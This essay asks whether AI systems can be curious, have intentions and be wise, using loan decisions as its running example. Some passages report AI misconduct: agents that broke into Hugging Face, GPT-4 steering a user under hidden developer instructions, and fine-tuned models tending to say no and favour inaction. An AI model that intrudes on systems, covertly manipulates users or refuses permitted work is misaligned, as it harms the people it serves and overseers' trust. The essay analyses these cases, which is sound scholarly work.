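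Running commands and reading the results is not enough to make an agent curious. A script that downloads a credit record every night does the same, and nobody would call it curious. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train agents on tasks, does change the weights, but usually before the agent goes to work. It therefore cannot revise a prediction in response to a file the agent has just read.

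### Finding something and ignoring it

Berlyne's account begins with a person noticing that something doesn't fit. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents react to surprises. They left the complete solution to a task where the agent was likely to come across it, then counted how often the agent saw the solution and how often it did anything with it, such as opening the file.

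In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the three main models saw the solution in about 80 percent of runs but used it in 37 to 50 percent. The gap was much wider in AppWorld, where agents manage simulated emails, calendars and other apps. The list of commands included one that "returns the complete solution to this task". OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b saw this description in 97.5 percent of runs and called the command in 0.5 percent. In a set of programming tasks, a file whose name included an instruction to read it first did no better than one with an ordinary name.

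When an agent leaves the solution alone, it usually seems to have overlooked it, rather than suspected a trap or thought that using it would be cheating. Engländer and colleagues had another model read the written reasoning from runs in which gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7 saw the solution and did not use it. In most of these runs, the reasoning never mentioned the solution, or mentioned it and moved on. The reviewing model found no case of suspicion, and the agent said it preferred its own approach in fewer than 5 percent of the runs. Written reasoning may not reveal everything that affects a model's choice, but other results also suggest that agents overlook the solution. Giving gpt-oss-120b more room to reason raised its rate of use on Terminal-Bench from 11 to 37 percent, and a message prompting it to reflect when it found the solution raised the rate to 53 percent.

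The models in these experiments were well behind the best systems of 2026, so the exact figures will soon be out of date. Adding a dedicated file-editing tool improved performance on programming tasks but made agents less likely to follow up what they found. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks also made them less likely to do so. If a bank gave its system a purpose-built form editor and trained it on thousands of routine applications, the system could become better at ordinary files but more likely to pass over the car park.

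### How often chatbots ask curious questions

Borah and colleagues looked for curiosity in ordinary conversations. They extracted questions from four public chat datasets and had GPT-5 mini separate the curious ones from routine requests. They report that 17 to 28 percent of the questions were curious.

The share of questions that are curious depends on what counts as a question. In the WildChat dataset, software picked out 75,543 possible questions, and the classifier rejected about a third of them as quiz items, role-play dialogue and the like. The 19,755 curious questions are 26 percent of all the possible questions but 39 percent of those the classifier accepted as genuine.

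The low share also does not show that machines lack something people have. In one of the four datasets, OASST1, human volunteers wrote the assistant's replies. By the same calculation, 28 percent of their genuine questions were curious, compared with 21 to 39 percent in the three datasets with real chatbots. The conversations differed in other ways, so this is not a fair comparison, but the volunteers were not obviously more curious than the chatbots.

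How often a model asks curious questions also depends strongly on its instructions. In a small pilot with 80 user messages, GPT-5 mini included a curious question in 1 percent of its replies when told to answer directly, 53 percent when told to ask if necessary, and 84 percent when told to be curious. The number of questions therefore reflects the instructions at least as much as any lasting tendency in the model.

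Users do not always welcome more questions. Borah and colleagues showed 50 people a series of user messages, each with a direct answer, a routine question and a curious question as possible replies. Participants usually preferred the direct answer and found it more natural, but they more often picked the curious question as the one that would keep them thinking. A question counted as useful if it aroused curiosity, was acceptable to ask and did not feel like a burden. Participants agreed that 18 of the curious questions met this standard and 39 did not, and they were divided over another 36. They were most open to questions when the user wanted advice or help with creative work or research.

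Someone who wants a recipe can reasonably prefer that a system answer without asking a question first. But a system assessing a loan applicant may turn her down if it doesn't ask. The question she needs it to ask may be routine.

### Who chooses what to investigate

Research is the obvious place to look for the fifth condition. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 in model credit and access to powerful processors. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a conference. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

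The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first hypotheses resembled those the human researchers had started with, but they abandoned these hypotheses too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours based on weak experiments, and used its remaining time to argue that no solution existed. David Africa, one of the graders, wrote that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious flaws, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

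Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the opposite mistake with its budget. It spent nearly all of it in two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. The paper it wrote had many of the same weaknesses.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and that the co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment or got locked into an early idea. An agent that has 110 hours left and doesn't look for a seventh approach seems incurious on the functional reading, but it may instead have misjudged how much it could do in that time.

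Because people supplied the research questions, the experiment tested only how agents choose what to pursue within a question. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The company claims to have an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text that its coding agents produce, and people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

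These are OpenAI's own measurements, and they don't show that its agents can't choose a research question. A company may have people set its priorities because it wants to keep control of them. So the fifth condition remains largely untested.

That matters less for delegated decisions than it might seem. A loan officer doesn't choose who applies for a loan either, and nobody thinks this disqualifies her. The applicant needs someone who will investigate their case, which requires at most the first four conditions.

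### Why a decider should look for missing facts

A decider that doesn't look for missing facts has to decide on whatever it was given. Suppose a bank gains $100 on a loan that the customer repays and loses $300 on one that she doesn't. An applicant's file shows that her income halved in March but not why, and 70 percent of people with files like hers repay. The expected result of lending to her is:

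$$0.7 \times 100 - 0.3 \times 300 = -20$$

Based on this file, the bank should refuse. But suppose half of these applicants were on unpaid leave and are now back at work, and that 95 percent of them repay, compared with 45 percent of the rest. If the bank asks about March, it can lend to the first group at an expected gain of $80 each and refuse the second, for an average gain of $40 per applicant, minus the cost of an email. A system that never asks would do the arithmetic correctly each time but refuse all of them, including the people back at work, most of whom would have repaid.

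However, the calculation does not require curiosity in Amayuelas and colleagues' sense. It favors asking about March because the answer could change the decision, so a system could ask purely to make the bank more money. A system that acted to improve its predictions might also ask about the applicant's divorce, which could teach it a great deal that has no bearing on the loan. The linking premise is therefore more plausible if it requires a reliable tendency to look for facts that could change the outcome.

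A bank can supply part of that tendency with a rule, such as "if income has fallen by a third, ask why". But rules only cover the gaps their writers anticipated, and they probably didn't anticipate a car park. For the rest, the bank has to rely on the system to notice what doesn't fit, or on an officer who is supposed to check its work but may not look. The bank could measure how well the system does this by adapting the method of Engländer and colleagues. It would put a decisive but unexpected fact into a sample of old files and count how often the system follows it up. It could test its officers with the same files.

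## Can a machine have intentions?

A loan system that emails an applicant about a missing payslip seems to be trying to complete her file. Whether it has an intention depends on which of three meanings of "intention" we use.

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something, as the loan officer's belief that the payslip is missing is about the payslip. Acting with an aim is different, and Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* is the classic book on it. When the officer phones an employer to check a salary, that purpose explains the call. Holding a plan over time is different from both. An officer who decides on Monday to review a file on Friday has that intention all week, even while asleep. Michael Bratman's work deals largely with such plans, which commit people to doing things later.

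A person can have intentions in one sense without having them in the others. A belief that it is raining involves no aim, and someone who brushes a wasp off her sleeve acts with an aim but needs no plan. A machine might also have intentions in one sense but not another.

### Intrinsic and derived intentionality

Suppose someone looks into a yard and thinks, "There is a dog in the yard." Her thought means something to her, and if the yard is empty, she is mistaken. A thermometer's reading of 22°C also seems to be about something, but it means nothing to the thermometer. If the room is at 15°C, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. Keshet uses these examples to explain a distinction based on the philosopher John Searle's work. The thought has intrinsic intentionality, while the reading has only derived intentionality, because its meaning comes from the people who make and use thermometers.

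Keshet puts language models in the same class as the thermometer, based on two older arguments. Searle argued that manipulating symbols according to formal rules is not enough for understanding. Stevan Harnad's "symbol grounding problem" is how symbols could have a meaning of their own if they are connected only to other symbols, as in a dictionary of a language you don't speak. Many current models process images or sound as well as text, but Keshet cites studies in which the text dominates their output and the other inputs influence it too little.

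Derived meaning is enough for some purposes. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a model's output can be true or false because of its designers' intentions, even if its use of names lacks the usual connection to human speakers. So the sentence "We have not received your payslip" can be false and harm the applicant, whether or not it means anything to the system that produced it.

It is harder to say whether anything inside a model is about the world. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and changing that representation changed the model's behaviour. Training on sequences of symbols can produce states that track something other than symbols. But Freire and colleagues warn that such states do not settle whether a model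 has knowledge or understanding in the human sense. Keshet's supporters could add that the liquid in a thermometer also tracks the temperature and controls the reading.

The disagreement is about what makes a state mean something to the system itself, which the inner reading requires. Keshet accepts that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, so his definition doesn't exclude machines in principle. His two examples are clear, but they don't give us a way to classify the cases in between, such as a bee whose dance shows other bees where the flowers are. Without a way to classify the bee, it is hard to classify the model with confidence.

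### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett proposed a way to attribute aims to a system without first settling what goes on inside it. A chess program's opponent could try to predict its next move from its code, but it is much easier to assume that the program wants to protect its queen and believes that a bishop is threatening it. Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes his definition of an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". A thermostat is a marginal case, because saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees adds little to saying that it switches the boiler on below 20. Attributing wants to the chess program is more useful, because it helps to predict moves in thousands of positions that no one has seen before.

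Freire and colleagues interpret the stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about a system's real nature. If so, good predictions don't show that the chess program has aims. But on the definition that List quotes, any system we can predict this way is an intentional system, and there is no further fact to discover. List notes that many people will find this too dependent on the interpreter, and he asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent. For example, a rejected loan applicant might correctly predict further refusals by assuming that the loan system dislikes her. If a typing error left a zero off her income, the error explains the refusals better and also lets her predict that correcting it will get her the loan.

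Dennett's approach has encouraged some philosophers to attribute aims to language models. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) discusses cases of "novel reference", in which a model appears to introduce a new name for something. A library contains only names that writers have already used, so these cases suggest that a model is more than a store of other people's words. The argument relies on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if we can explain its behaviour well by assuming that it has them and is rational. Even someone unsure about interpretationism should become somewhat more confident that models have intentions.

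The size of the increase depends on how plausible she finds the theory. If *I* stands for interpretationism and *M* for the claim that models have intentions, her overall confidence is:

$$P(M) = P(I)\,P(M \mid I) + P(\text{not } I)\,P(M \mid \text{not } I)$$

Suppose she gives interpretationism a 30 percent chance of being true. If it is true, novel reference raises her confidence in *M* from 20 to 60 percent. If it is false, her confidence stays at 5 percent. Her overall confidence then rises from 9.5 to 21.5 percent, so she should take the evidence seriously but still think models probably lack intentions.

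*AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers the AI agents that Park and colleagues built on language models in 2023. These agents consult their goals when deciding whether to pay attention to something new, and one agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. For a philosopher who takes desires to be dispositions to behave in certain ways, the agent needs more than a written goal to count as wanting a party. It would have to behave across many situations like something that wants one, for instance by looking for another room if the first is taken.

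In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question into whether models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. They argue that models meet key conditions of several leading theories of representation. This supports the claim that a model's internal states are about something, but a system could represent the world in detail without aiming at anything, as a map does.

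Freire and colleagues find no strong evidence that AI systems have real intentionality or the kinds of agency that people attribute to them. They report a dispute about whether models mean to communicate. Montemayor argued that GPT-3 did not, because it had no communicative goals or motivations and could not take part in joint activities. Attah replied that models may have communicative intentions in a weak sense, because they select from a system of possible choices. Freire and colleagues doubt that a wide range of possible outputs is enough, since a lottery machine has that too but does not intend to communicate the winning number.

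Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, objects that people set the "intentions" of AI systems from outside, which makes the systems tools. But a loan officer also gets her aims at work from the bank, and she still acts on them. Rehak could answer that the officer has other aims and can resign if the bank asks too much. That difference is important, but it concerns her independence, not whether she is trying to check a salary when she phones an employer. Rehak also claims that AI systems have no internal representation at all, which is hard to reconcile with the Othello experiment.

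### The drone test

Computer scientists have developed tests for whether an agent acts with an aim. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on their work. In its simplest definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome.

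A delivery drone can take a fast, noisy route or a slow, quiet one. It scores routes only on early arrival, which adds 10 points, and noise, which subtracts 2. The fast route scores 8 and the slow route 0, so the drone takes the fast one. To find out what it intended, we guarantee early arrival on both routes, then guarantee noise on both instead, and check each time whether the slow route scores at least as high as the fast one.

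| Route | Normal score | Score if early arrival is guaranteed | Score if noise is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Slow | 0 | 10 | −2 |

If the drone would arrive early either way, it would prefer the slow, quiet route, so it intended to arrive early. If both routes were noisy, it would still take the fast one, so the noise was a side effect. In symbols, an outcome passes the test if:

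$$U(\text{fast}) \le U(\text{slow, with the outcome guaranteed})$$

Early arrival passes because 8 is less than 10, and noise fails because 8 is more than −2.

The full definitions in both papers require the smallest set of outcomes that passes, so that a side effect doesn't count as intended just because it is combined with an intended outcome. If we guarantee both early arrival and noise, the slow route scores 10 minus 2, which equals the fast route's 8, so the pair passes. But early arrival also passes by itself, so the noise is excluded.

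Combinations are necessary because an agent can have several reasons for an action, and guaranteeing only one of the outcomes it wants may not change its choice. Suppose the fast route also saves battery power worth 5 points, which brings its score to 13. Guaranteeing early arrival raises the slow route's score only to 10, and guaranteeing the battery saving raises it only to 5. Guaranteeing both raises it to 15, which beats the fast route. The drone therefore intended both, although each would fail the test alone. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example is Louis, who plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. He would have planted it even if one of them had been about to die anyway, because he would still have wanted to kill the other. If we tested each death separately, we would conclude that he intended neither.

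The result can also depend on which alternatives we compare the action with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who accepts a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. But if his alternative is another job with the same pay, he intends only to impress her. Similarly, anyone testing a loan system that refuses an applicant has to decide whether to compare the refusal with approving the loan, referring the application to an officer, or both.

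Ward and colleagues changed the earlier definitions partly because of a problem with outcomes an agent can't control. They imagine an algorithm that recommends videos and earns a reward when the user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the algorithm an even higher reward. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending to bring about an outcome, the algorithm intends the user to "watch" only when he is asleep, since that earns the highest reward. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the algorithm instead intends him to watch when its choice of video keeps him watching, but not when he falls asleep, because it can't influence whether he does.

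### From the drone to real systems

We know the drone's goal because we made up its scores. Nobody can look up a real AI system's scores, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test. The experimenter guarantees an outcome in the system's surroundings and checks whether the system changes what it does. They prove that this test agrees with the original definition for an agent that acts in its own best interests in all circumstances and changes course only if it gains from the change.

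Real systems may not meet those conditions. Ward and colleagues also acknowledge that the behavioural test could attribute intentions to a very broad range of systems. A thermostat seems to pass, because it leaves the boiler off if someone warms the room with a log fire. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a system has intentions in any demanding sense. The test is more useful for telling which of two possible aims better explains a system's behaviour.

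In one experiment, researchers trained a program to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run there. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the program ignored the coin and kept running. By Ward and colleagues' test, it had not intended to get the coin. Another program, trained with coins in many places, did change its route when the coin moved, so getting the coin was its aim. The two programs would have looked much the same in levels where the coin was at the end.

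Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a model from 2023. When a user thought he was having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it advised him to chew the aspirin unless he was allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended him to get medical help. In another conversation, GPT-4 had instructions from developers to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit and stopped when the user mentioned bananas, but kept hinting if he mentioned apples.

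A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, in which case the test is wrong and GPT-4 did not intend to teach him. Or GPT-4 may have recognized the text from the start, and the name made avoiding harm matter more to its answer than being helpful, in which case the test may be right. On either interpretation, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4, because naming the explosive also affected GPT-4's answer.

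These conversations are demonstrations and do not measure how often GPT-4 behaves this way. A language model can also give different answers to the same question because it samples its words. To apply the test properly, an experimenter would need to run each version many times and compare the rates.

A bank could use the test to check why its system refuses people. If the system turns down an applicant from a poor neighbourhood, supposedly to avoid a loss, the bank could rerun her file with a government fund guaranteeing the whole loan. If the system now approves her, that is evidence that it refused her to avoid the loss. If it still refuses her every time, avoiding a loss can't be the whole explanation, and the bank should look for another, perhaps by changing the address in her file. But mentioning the government fund could itself affect the answer, as mentioning C-4 did, so the bank would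 need to try several kinds of guarantee.

This bears on the linking premise. A loan applicant can reasonably demand that a lender refuse her because of her finances and not because of her address. If this demand is why a rightful lender needs intentions, then intentions in the functional sense may be enough, because the demand is about what the refusal depends on. Someone who thinks a lender must also understand its reasons needs a further argument.

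### Are a model's aims stable enough?

A test of this kind reveals a model's aim in particular circumstances, but the same model may seem to have a different aim at another time. Freire and colleagues report that the values models express can depend heavily on the prompt's wording. They also discuss the idea that a model is "a superposition of perspectives", able to answer from several incompatible moral standpoints without a settled one of its own.

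A change of this kind is a sign of instability only when the circumstances give no reason for it. If the bank tells its system to stop pursuing late payments and start checking new applications, the system should change what it does, as an officer should. But a system that pursues late payments when its instructions use the word "customers" and not when they use "clients" has no stable aim of recovering the bank's money, or at least none that we could use to predict what it will do.

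GPT-4 had the aim of making the user say "banana" only in a conversation where its instructions gave it that aim, so it makes more sense to attribute the aim to the model under those instructions than to the model in general. People's aims can also be temporary. An actor may try to make the audience laugh on Friday and cry on Saturday. But he remains the same person with a life outside the theatre, and he can usually explain why he took both parts. It is unclear whether a language model has anything comparable that persists across its roles.

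Holding a plan is the most demanding of the three kinds of intention in this respect. Ward and colleagues list a requirement, from Hal Ashton's work on defining intent for algorithms, that an agent can intend the results of its future actions only if it is committed to taking them. They think their definition meets this requirement because it applies to an agent's whole policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. But a policy can be fixed without containing any particular plan. A language model's weights stay the same while an agent works, but the agent's plan is usually in its context or stored notes, and the agent may drop the plan when new text arrives. For example, one of Kirgis and colleagues' research agents cut its planned exploration short.

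An agent would count as committed to a plan if it continued through setbacks and stopped only for good reasons, since sensible people change their plans when they learn something new. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) tested whether AI agents keep a coherent objective through a series of failures, and they regard the results as evidence of goal persistence. But persistence alone could also be a sign of rigidity, like that of the CoinRun program that ran past the coin. A bank that relies on an agent to follow up a missing payslip should check that the agent keeps trying after a bounced email and stops when the payslip arrives.

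People often explain what agents do by attributing a motive to them. In August 2026, for example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cited an apparent motive to explain the conduct of the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face. On Ward and colleagues' account, such an explanation can turn out to be false. If agents break into a system to get information, they should be less likely to do so when they already have it. Anyone who attributes that motive is committed to something like this prediction, and could check it in a simulation.

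Saying that AI agents had a motive is only a figure of speech if the speaker doesn't think the motive supports any prediction about what the agents would have done in different circumstances. It may then lead investigators to stop looking for a fault in the agents' instructions or training. The speaker doesn't have to claim that the agents felt curious or frustrated, that they deserve blame, or that the model has the same motive in all its other uses.

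### Harm without intent

In many areas of law, a person's liability depends on what they intended. If machines have no intentions, a company might escape liability by replacing its employees with software. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, think the law can already prevent this, since it has long dealt with corporations, which have no minds, and with people whose thoughts no one can observe.

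One method is to ascribe an intention. In American tort law, which covers compensation for harm, someone who acts knowing that harm is substantially certain to follow is treated as if he wanted it. So a person who flew the drone knowing how loud it would be could count as intending the noise, although Ward and colleagues' test classifies it as a side effect. The other is to apply an objective standard. A driver who takes less care than a reasonable person would is liable for an accident, whatever he meant to do.

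Ayres and Balkin want to use both methods for AI. The law would presume that programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, and it would require reasonable care from the people and companies that design, maintain and use them. Their general rule is that nobody should get a lower duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one, so where the law requires more than reasonable care from a human, it would require the same when a program does the work. For example, a company whose software manages a client's money as a trustee would owe the client the highest standard of care.

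Defamation shows why this is necessary. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a journalist that a politician committed loan fraud. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If a chatbot can't know or disregard anything, the politician could never win. Ayres and Balkin would treat the chatbot like a defective product, so a court would ask whether its designers had taken reasonable care over the training data, filters and testing. A warning to users would not excuse a careless design. A person would still be acting with actual malice if they deliberately prompted the chatbot for damaging claims about the politician, regardless of whether they were true, and then published them.

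Ayres and Balkin use the purpose of the malice rule to justify treating people and programs differently. If people could lose a lawsuit over every honest mistake, many would be afraid to criticise politicians. A program has no political liberty and isn't afraid of being sued. This argument would still apply to a program that passed the drone test, so it doesn't depend on their claim that current programs lack human-like intentions.

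However, companies that make chatbots might fear being sued and block accurate statements about politicians along with false ones, so their users would learn less. Ayres and Balkin consider the interests of listeners, but reply that the law already allows politicians to sue malicious speakers whom other people want to hear. This does not fully answer the objection, because carelessness is easier to prove than malice. Courts would have to avoid treating every false statement as proof of a careless design.

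Gervais and Nay criticise Ayres and Balkin for denying that AI systems can have intentions. They argue that the law uses intent to allocate responsibility and has never treated it as only a description of someone's state of mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man claimed he had been joking when he agreed to sell his farm. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had given the buyer reason to think he was serious. American statutes also recognise contracts that software makes without human review at the time, and Gervais and Nay explain that the decision to use the software supplies the necessary intent.

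The two proposals are similar in practice. Ayres and Balkin would also ascribe intentions to programs where necessary, and both proposals leave legal responsibility with people and organisations. Gervais and Nay go further by suggesting factors that courts could use to decide when to treat a system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. Neither proposal requires a court to decide whether a machine has an inner life.

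Both the presumption about intent and the duty of care depend on what was foreseeable. This could be a weakness, because a developer might say that no one could have predicted the exact steps by which an agent caused harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that accepting this excuse would misplace responsibility. A bank can predict that a system with access to both applicants' records and email might send those records to a stranger, even if it cannot predict which sentence will lead the system to do so.

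These rules mostly apply after something has gone wrong. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) consider designing AI agents to obey human laws in the first place. Some laws forbid acts done with a particular intention, such as deceiving a lender in order to get money. For these laws, designers would need to decide what counts as that intention in an agent. A behavioural test could help. If an agent stops giving a lender false figures when it is certain to get the loan without them, it was probably giving them to get the loan.

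## Can a machine be wise?

A loan system can have a clear aim, such as keeping losses down, and still pursue it foolishly. When the only factory in a town closes, the system might call in every late loan at once and bankrupt customers who would have found work and paid by the summer. An experienced loan officer would probably wait. People who object to handing such decisions to machines often say the officer has wisdom and the system does not, but they can mean two different things by this.

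### Aristotle and the psychologists

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes practical wisdom as the ability to deliberate well about how to live and act. He says young people can be good at geometry but do not seem to have practical wisdom, because it deals with particular situations, which people come to know only through long experience. (The encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* also treats wisdom as something people grow in.) Aristotle also thinks nobody can have practical wisdom without good character. A clever lender can find the means to any end, including a bad one, but to be practically wise she must also want the right things for her customers and her bank.

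Psychologists have tried to divide wisdom into measurable parts. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) compares several of the resulting models. The Berlin Wisdom Model treats wisdom as expertise in important and difficult matters of life. Balance Theory emphasises using one's knowledge for the common good by balancing one's own interests against other people's and the short term against the long. The models differ, but they all include skills for monitoring and steering one's own thinking, such as recognising the limits of one's knowledge. Most people show these skills at least sometimes, so on this account wisdom isn't limited to a few sages.

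The psychologists' account suits the functional reading, because a researcher can score how someone reasons about a hard problem. On Aristotle's account, a machine that reasoned superbly would also need to have learned its judgment by living, and to care about the right things.

### Managing one's own strategies

Johnson and colleagues, a group of psychologists and computer scientists, think wisdom exists to deal with "intractable" problems, which analysis cannot solve. A problem can be intractable because it involves conflicting values that have no common scale. In one of their examples, Willa's children are quarrelling about money, and she has to weigh the money against their relationship as siblings. A problem can also be intractable because nobody can list the possible outcomes or give them probabilities, because the situation is unlike anything the person has experienced, or because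 the calculation would take too long.

People approach such problems with what Johnson and colleagues call object-level strategies, which produce a possible answer. Some are rules of thumb, such as "prioritise family relationships". Another is narrative thinking, in which a person builds a causal story of how the situation arose and where it could lead. Others are formal procedures, such as calculating a patient's risk score.

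People have many of these strategies, which often conflict. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both sound advice, but in different situations. A wise person therefore also needs metacognitive strategies, which manage the others by finding the information they need, choosing between them when they conflict, and checking that the answer makes sense. For example, when Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, realises that she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms, she asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history, considers whether his knowledge fits this case, and adopts his view.

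### A loan for a bakery

Suppose a baker asks her bank for a second loan. She has missed two payments on her first one since the council dug up the road outside her shop. The bank would gain $1,000 if she repaid the new loan and lose $3,000 if she didn't, so it breaks even when the chance of repayment is 75 percent. The officer puts that chance at 85 percent if the road reopens by spring and 40 percent if it doesn't. If *q* is the chance that the road reopens in time, lending makes sense when:

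$$0.85q + 0.40(1-q) \ge 0.75$$

This works out at a *q* of about 78 percent or more. The arithmetic is easy, but nobody has a reliable figure for *q*.

The baker then offers her house as security. If selling it would cover the debt, the bank can't lose money, so its calculation favours lending whatever happens to the road. But the baker's elderly mother also lives in the house, and the calculation doesn't include her.

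The officer's object-level strategies conflict. "Don't throw good money after bad" and the bank's scoring formula, which counts the missed payments, both favour refusing. "Stand by a good customer in a bad patch" favours lending, as does the story in which the roadworks explain everything. Johnson and colleagues name six metacognitive strategies that could help her.

| Strategy | What it involves | What the officer does |
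|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | Being aware of what one does and doesn't know | Admits that she is guessing about the road |
| Epistemic deference | Accepting the judgment of people who know more | Uses the council engineer's estimate instead of her own |
| Perspective seeking | Drawing on several points of view | Asks the mother what she thinks of the plan |
| Context adaptability | Noticing what makes a case like or unlike others | Sees that the scoring formula learned from shops on open roads |
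| Scenario flexibility | Considering different ways things could go | Imagines that the loan has failed because customers got used to another bakery |
| Viewpoint balancing | Recognising and reconciling conflicting interests | Weighs the business and the bank's money against the mother's home |

She might offer a smaller loan without the house as security, with payments starting when the road reopens. Another officer could go through the same steps, refuse the loan and help the baker close the shop in an orderly way, and that might be wise too. The scheme does not identify one correct decision, but it explains why it would be unwise to accept the house as security just because the figures now look good.

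However, a swindler could use most of the same strategies. He knows which facts he is missing, studies his victims' point of view, and imagines how the plan could fail. Aristotle would call him clever. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that wisdom involves more than metacognition, and that most psychological models of it also include concern for other people. They suggest that serving the common good may often be the best policy even for a selfish person, because he has to deal with the same people again and protect his reputation. That gives the swindler no reason to spare a stranger he will never meet again, so a bank can't assume that a system with excellent metacognition will also treat its customers well.

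### What current models do badly

Johnson and colleagues consider metacognition the weak point of today's AI. They accept that language models have a rudimentary form of it. Models can sort maths problems by the method that would solve them and, for easier problems, can tell whether a step went in the right direction. But models often invent an answer when they should admit ignorance, and they misjudge their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. The paper is an opinion article with no new experiments, and most of the model studies it cites appeared in 2024 or 2025.

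Later models are much better at problems that have right answers. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, tested GPT-5 for well-known mistakes about probability. In the most famous one, people read a description of Linda that fits the stereotype of a feminist, and judge it more likely that she is a feminist and a bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Some people even rate a combination as more likely than either of its parts. GPT-5 still rated some combinations above one of their parts, but never above both. It also almost perfectly followed the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one, which people in the comparison data sometimes broke.

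A bank would welcome that consistency, but it wouldn't help with the baker's mother. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make the general point in their title, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. An agent can also be accurate without being humble. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) evaluates whether AI agents show humility when the knowledge available to them conflicts. An agent that finds two different incomes for an applicant might pick the correct one without mentioning the conflict, and the officer would not know there was anything to check.

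The research agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had a related weakness. They answered serious criticism by adding caveats, which is a different skill from acting on the criticism. In Johnson and colleagues' terms, they had the input they needed but did not use it to change strategy.

### The pull of inaction

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on problems with no plainly correct answer. The first of its four studies gave 22 dilemmas to 285 people from a representative American sample and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Nine of the dilemmas set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. The other 13 set the benefits of an action against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide.

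The models were more altruistic than people in the group problems. In the moral dilemmas, they showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing. People often show this bias too, judging harm from an action more severely than the same harm from a failure to act.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the models chose the altruistic option 99.25 percent of the time on average when it required no change, such as staying in a job that you hate but that helps a lot of people. When the altruistic option required action, they chose it only about half the time. People chose it about half the time in both kinds of case.

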